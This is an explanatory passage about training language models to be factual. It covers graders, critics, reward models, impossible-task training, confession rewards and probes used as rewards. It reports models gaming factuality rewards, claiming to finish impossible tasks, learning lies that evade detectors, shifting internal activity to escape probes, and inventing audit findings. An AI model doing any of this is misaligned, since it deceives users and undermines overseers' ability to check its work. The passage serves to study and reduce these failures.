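In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-based web browser. The model searched for pages, saved passages from them and wrote an answer that cited those passages. Human graders then compared pairs of answers and checked each claim against the quoted passages, which took much less work than researching the subject themselves.

The software behind DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) blocked any quotation that didn't match its source word for word. Graders found its answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on questions people had typed into Google, and 67% of the time on open-ended questions from a Reddit forum. When it declined to answer about a third of the questions, those figures rose to roughly 90% and 80%.

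Requiring exact quotation stops a model from inventing passages, but the passages it quotes can still mislead. When GopherCite was asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the advertising slogan. The model also chooses which passages the grader sees, so a one-sided selection can look like solid support. If the grader doesn't notice, training rewards that selection, as it does any other error the grader misses.

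### Automatic graders that search for evidence

A person needs a long time to check a long response properly. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite an estimate of $4 per response for human checking, which is too expensive for training that requires scoring many thousands of responses. They used an automatic checker called VeriScore. A language model splits the response into separate claims, a search engine looks for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. They reduced this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel.

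A model rewarded for the share of its claims that the evidence supports can raise that share by saying less. An answer with 50 claims, 45 of them supported, scores 90%, while one safe sentence scores 100%. The model can also pad its answer with true statements that nobody asked for. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early run, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

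Chen and colleagues therefore used a reward with three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

F is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a copy of the original model prefers the new answer to its own, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and general quality.

Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 45 are supported. The first term gives them 0.91 and 0.88, so the short answer scores higher. With λ = 0.01 and natural logarithms, the totals are 0.93 and 0.92, and the short answer is still ahead. With λ = 0.1 they are 1.15 and 1.27, so the longer answer scores higher despite its five unsupported claims.

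The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B trained with different versions of the reward, averaged over six test sets. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
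| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

GPT-4o least often preferred the answers from the model with the best factual scores, because they were full of general statements with little relevance. Adding the quality term to that model's reward brought the preference rate back above 50%, but lowered the share of claims that were supported from 74.5% to 67.1%. When the reward depended only on this share, answers made fewer claims (about 40 instead of 46) but a larger number of supported ones, so the model did not raise its score just by saying less.

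No human checked these results, and both the training and the evaluation relied on versions of VeriScore. Some of the gain could therefore come from a writing style that scores well on VeriScore. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and used different models for the two versions to reduce it.

Rewarding detail can also make a model less accurate. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a small model's biographies for the number of facts, the proportion that were true and overall quality. The model learned to add many facts and sacrifice accuracy, because the extra detail raised its reward more than the errors lowered it.

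*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a single reward for the whole response, which avoids having to weigh detail against accuracy. A verifier model compares the response with retrieved documents and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced the share of false claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while training it on VeriScore reduced the share to 40.6%. On a test of general chat quality, the model's score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward.

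The biographies improved because the model dropped most of its false claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

However, this reward does not favour informative answers. "I don't know" contains nothing to contradict, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. Only the KL penalty pushes the model to keep answering. When the penalty's weight was low, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative responses. Tripling the weight prevented this.

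The verifier looks only for contradictions, so an invented detail can also earn the full reward if the retrieved documents don't mention the matter. The researchers left out training questions for which they found fewer than three documents. Leaving these out makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but it also removes many of the obscure subjects on which models are most likely to fabricate.

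*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared before training, and adds a preference model's score for readability and a penalty for excessive length. The length penalty discourages padding, while Chen and colleagues' detail term discourages answers with too little detail. To choose between them, a developer first has to see how a model is exploiting the factuality score.

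### Critics that help human graders

A critic model reads an answer and lists possible errors, and a human grader decides which are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known example. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Compared with unaided reviewers, contractors using the critic caught far more inserted bugs but also reported more nonexistent ones.

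The value of the exchange depends on how much the false alarms reduce the reward for true answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic raises the detection rate for fabrications from 20% to 60% but also leads the grader to reject 5% of true answers. As before, an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns 0.2.

| | Fabricated answer | Sound answer | "I don't know" |
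|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Grader with critic | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.2 |

The critic makes fabrication score lower than abstention and takes only a tenth of a point from sound answers. The false alarm rate would have to reach 40% before abstaining scored as well as a sound answer. False alarms do more damage if they fall mainly on one kind of true statement. For example, if the critic flags most unfamiliar names, the model will learn to leave them out even when they are correct.

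A critic can help a grader only with the errors it points out. A grader who accepts the critic's comments without checking them adds little, and one who dismisses them catches no more errors than before. If both miss a plausible falsehood, the model being trained still receives the full reward for it.

### Reward models that distrust unfamiliar claims

In RLHF, most of the scores come from a reward model, which can also be mistaken about facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the direction of these mistakes matters. The policy may leave out a true claim if the reward model scores it too low, but it learns to invent more if invented claims are scored too high.

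A reward model is likely to overrate fabricated claims when developers train it on answers from a more knowledgeable system. Many of those answers contain facts the reward model has not learned, and they carry high scores. The reward model can then learn that unfamiliar claims usually deserve a high score, and it will give high scores to claims the policy invents.

To fix this, Kang and colleagues collect the training answers from the same base model that the reward model is built on. The two models have the same gaps in their knowledge, so when a subject is unfamiliar to the reward model, the sampled answers about it are mostly wrong and have low scores. The reward model therefore learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Kang and colleagues call such a reward model conservative.

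They tested this with Llama 2 7B on biographies and on the plots of books and films. An automatic fact checker scored the sampled answers, giving +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. If a claim has probability p of being true, adding it changes the score by 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average, which is positive when p is above 60%. This confidence threshold applies to each claim separately, so one mistake does not ruin an otherwise good biography. But the policy receives only the reward model's estimates of these scores, so adding a false claim still raises the reward on average if the reward model scores such claims as true more than 60% of the time.

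| Training | True facts, share of all facts in biographies | True facts, share of all facts in plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| RL with a conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The outputs of the two policies trained by reinforcement learning contained about the same number of true facts, so the difference came from false claims. All other training details were the same, so the comparison is fairly clean. However, the same automatic fact checker produced both the labels and the results, and the experiment covered only one small model and two narrow kinds of text.

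The conservative model's answers become vague on unfamiliar subjects and can still contain errors. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, Jim Henson's early television puppet show, the fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog owned by a boy called Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer but wrong about the format. The method also relies on the policy and the reward model having learned roughly the same facts. If the policy could search the web, a conservative reward model might penalize true claims from the search.

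### Tasks that the developer has made impossible

When a developer deliberately makes a task impossible, the grader doesn't have to search for a fabrication, because any claim to have completed the task is false. OpenAI describes this kind of training in its system card for GPT-5 (2025). The company gave the model coding tasks without the necessary network or hardware access, disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and removed important content from users' requests, such as the image a question was about. It then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task.

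This changes both sides of the break-even calculation. The grader knows that any claim of success is false, so it catches close to 100% of them, and admitting failure earns a reward instead of nothing. Shi and colleagues did the same for maths when they rewarded "I don't know" on spoiled problems.

The table compares GPT-5's reasoning version with the earlier o3. The first three rows give the share of responses classed as deceptive.

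| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Questions that need a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The largest drop is on missing images, which closely resemble the training, and the smallest is on AbstentionBench, whose questions vary widely. That pattern would fit a model that learned to recognise particular obstacles more than to recognise when it doesn't know something. But o3 and GPT-5 also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of any drop came from the impossible tasks. These tests also would not reveal a model that gives up too easily, because they contain nothing it could have completed.

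OpenAI ran a monitor over the reasoning text of a large sample of realistic conversations. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. On OpenAI's test set, the monitor caught 84% of deceptive cases, and 81% of its flags were correct. Its flags are probably less reliable in ordinary traffic, where deception is much rarer.

Not all of the improvement lasted. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gave the following deception rates for the next two reasoning versions.

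| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict rules for the output | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Some of the prompts about missing images included instructions such as "Only output an integer", and GPT-5.2 followed them. A model that does so cannot report that the image is missing, much as an RLVR policy has no useful way to put "I don't know" in an answer box. But strict instructions explain only part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 when the instructions were lenient. In the coding test, part of the increase came from tasks that did not match the code the model was working on, where GPT-5.2 tended to write the missing program from scratch. OpenAI calls this behavior arguably benign.

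In real traffic, meanwhile, the newer model was deceptive much less often. A developer would have needed both results to notice the new weakness with missing images without mistaking it for a general decline in honesty.

Benchmarks can also work against this training. The Decoder reports an experiment in which Asadi, O'Sullivan, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 visual questions without the images. When nothing indicated that an image was missing, the model answered as if it could see one. It usually scored higher this way than when the researchers told it there was no image and asked for its best guess. An accuracy score would therefore favour a model that pretends to see the image over one that openly guesses.

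### A separate reward for admitting faults

Developers can also leave the reward for the answer unchanged and add a second one. OpenAI's confessions method, an early proof of concept, adds a reward that depends only on how honestly the model reports its own conduct. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line", except that a model that reports its own misbehaviour keeps any reward it got from it.

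The separation matters because without it, confessing could lower the model's total reward. Suppose a fabrication earned 1 because the grader missed it, and honestly reporting it afterwards earns 0.5. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the model would end up with 0.5, so it would do better to stay silent and keep the 1. With separate rewards, it gets a total of 1.5 if it confesses and 1 if it denies the fabrication and the grader recognizes the denial as false.

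For the same reason, confessions do not discourage fabrication. An invented answer still earns the same reward, and a confession helps only if someone acts on it, for instance by warning the user or asking the model to try again. If a developer penalized confessed fabrications, the model would again have an incentive to hide them.

A grader also has to check the confession. The OpenAI researchers argue that a model is less likely to exploit a reward for honesty than the usual reward for a task. One reason to agree is that a confession can point to the false statement, and checking a specific statement is easier than searching a whole answer for errors. A denial doesn't point to anything to check, so a grader that missed the fabrication the first time may accept the denial as well. Training may also encourage false confessions like those in OpenAI's test.

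### Rewards from the model's internal activity

The probes from the previous section can sometimes distinguish a false answer from a true one when the text gives no sign, which makes them attractive as graders. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire developed a training method based on such probes, using Gemma 3 12B.

They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check claims in the model's long answers with web search, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from the model's internal activity. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retraction or correction. The model's reward is that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and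 relevance. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model, but most of this came from equipment that has to run alongside it:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model itself, which made fewer false claims.
- 35 points came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more careful.
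- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions resolving false claims.

The 58% reduction also required generating 32 versions of each correction and keeping the one the probes scored highest. The trained model alone gives the 10% reduction. The original model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections hallucinated about 31% less, so much of the benefit did not depend on reinforcement learning.

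The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not simply say less. But the probes detected only about 56 of every 100 hallucinations. Of those 56, the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and handled 24 badly.

Using a probe as a reward creates a new risk. If training penalises a certain pattern of internal activity, the model can stop fabricating, or it can keep fabricating with a different pattern. In the second case, the probe would also no longer be useful for detecting fabrication later.

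Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by having a frozen copy of the original model read the policy's text and running the reward probes on the copy's activity. Training doesn't change the copy, so the policy can affect that activity only through the text it writes, though it could still learn wording that makes the probes respond favourably. When the researchers later ran the probes on the trained model's own activity, the probes worked just as well for choosing corrections as before, so the signal seems to have survived. The researchers accept that longer training might change this.

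Wong and colleagues tested the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the policy as it changes. In a coding task that could be passed by cheating, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe had never detected. Later the model's internal activity also shifted, so the probe detected even less of the cheating. An ordinary penalty in the reward was enough to cause this shift. Leaving flagged responses out of the training data instead of penalising them prevented the shift but not all of the cheating. In their biography task, probes reduced fabrication only slightly, even after several improvements, while a more capable language-model judge with a lower threshold for flagging largely eliminated it.

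A probe can also alert human graders to possible lies, which looks safer because the grader still makes the decision. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated this with Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained facts that a truthful answer would reveal. In one, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened. The simulated grader gave 1 point for a truthful answer, −1 for a lie the detector flagged and 2 for a lie it missed.

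If the detector catches a fraction d of the lies, lying earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, which is more than the 1 point for the truth only if d is below one third. But in the experiment, policies trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector had caught less than about 75% of the lies in the original data.

This is probably because training moves the policy towards lies the detector misses, so the detection rate measured before training no longer applies. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers without sampling new ones, so it had less chance to find those lies. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic detection rates.

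Better detection solved the problem in this experiment. With a detector that caught 95% of the original lies, only 8% of the GRPO policy's answers were lies. Raising detection from about 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful answers, which seems a good trade. A strong KL penalty also kept the policy honest with the weaker detector, probably because the model it started from was already fairly honest. All the graders were simulated and always trusted the alarm, so the exact percentages would not carry over to human graders.

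### Blind spots of automatic graders

An automatic grader with web search can check every claim in a long answer, which few human graders have time to do. OpenAI used such a grader to measure GPT-5's hallucinations, and in a test it agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims. When they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors. Human checkers are therefore an imperfect standard for judging such a grader, and the 75% understates its accuracy.

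Language-model judges that don't look anything up do much worse. In an example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, correcting a factual error in a response barely raised its score from a judge of general quality, which gave more weight to thorough explanation. Wong and colleagues found that their judges missed more cheating when a response came with reassuring explanations, much as crowd-workers in a study by Hosking and colleagues marked fewer errors in assertive text. The tactics the model learned for getting past one judge also made three other judges less accurate. A second judge of the same kind may therefore catch few of the errors that the first one misses.

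They also found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be during training. Simulated judges that made random mistakes worked better than real judges of similar accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a policy to exploit. This suggests testing a grader on outputs from a policy trained against it, as well as on a fixed set of examples.

Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested whether a model can find known errors in documents. They planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase. They then asked Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, to find them in 60 of the papers.

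| Papers per request | Papers in total | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 8 | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the last row, the model returned neat tables of errors instead of reporting that it had failed to process the papers. The tables gave page numbers and supposed original wording, and they included phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. These phrases resemble the real planted ones, such as "dolphin choir", so the model seems to have produced the kind of finding the request suggested.

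A failure to open the papers would explain the collapse better than the larger batches to which Parekh and colleagues attribute it. The model found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers and almost none in batches of eight, and one extra paper is unlikely to make such a difference. The model also had to fetch every paper from a web address, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a failure at that step. If that happened, the model gave detailed answers about papers it had never seen, as o3 did with missing images.

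In the first two rows, where the model evidently read the papers, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 misspellings. The numbers are small, and each condition had only one run. Still, Nahar and colleagues found that people also recognise blatant falsehoods more often than subtle ones. Parekh and colleagues cite a larger test on 83 published papers with serious known errors, in which no leading model of 2025 found more than 21.1% of the errors.

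A program could have rejected the invented findings by searching the paper for each phrase the model claimed to have found there. The same check works for quotations in an answer, and comparing a report with the log of the model's actions can reveal that the model never ran a test it claimed to have run. Neither check would catch a real quotation that does not support the claim, or a reversed conclusion in otherwise accurate text.
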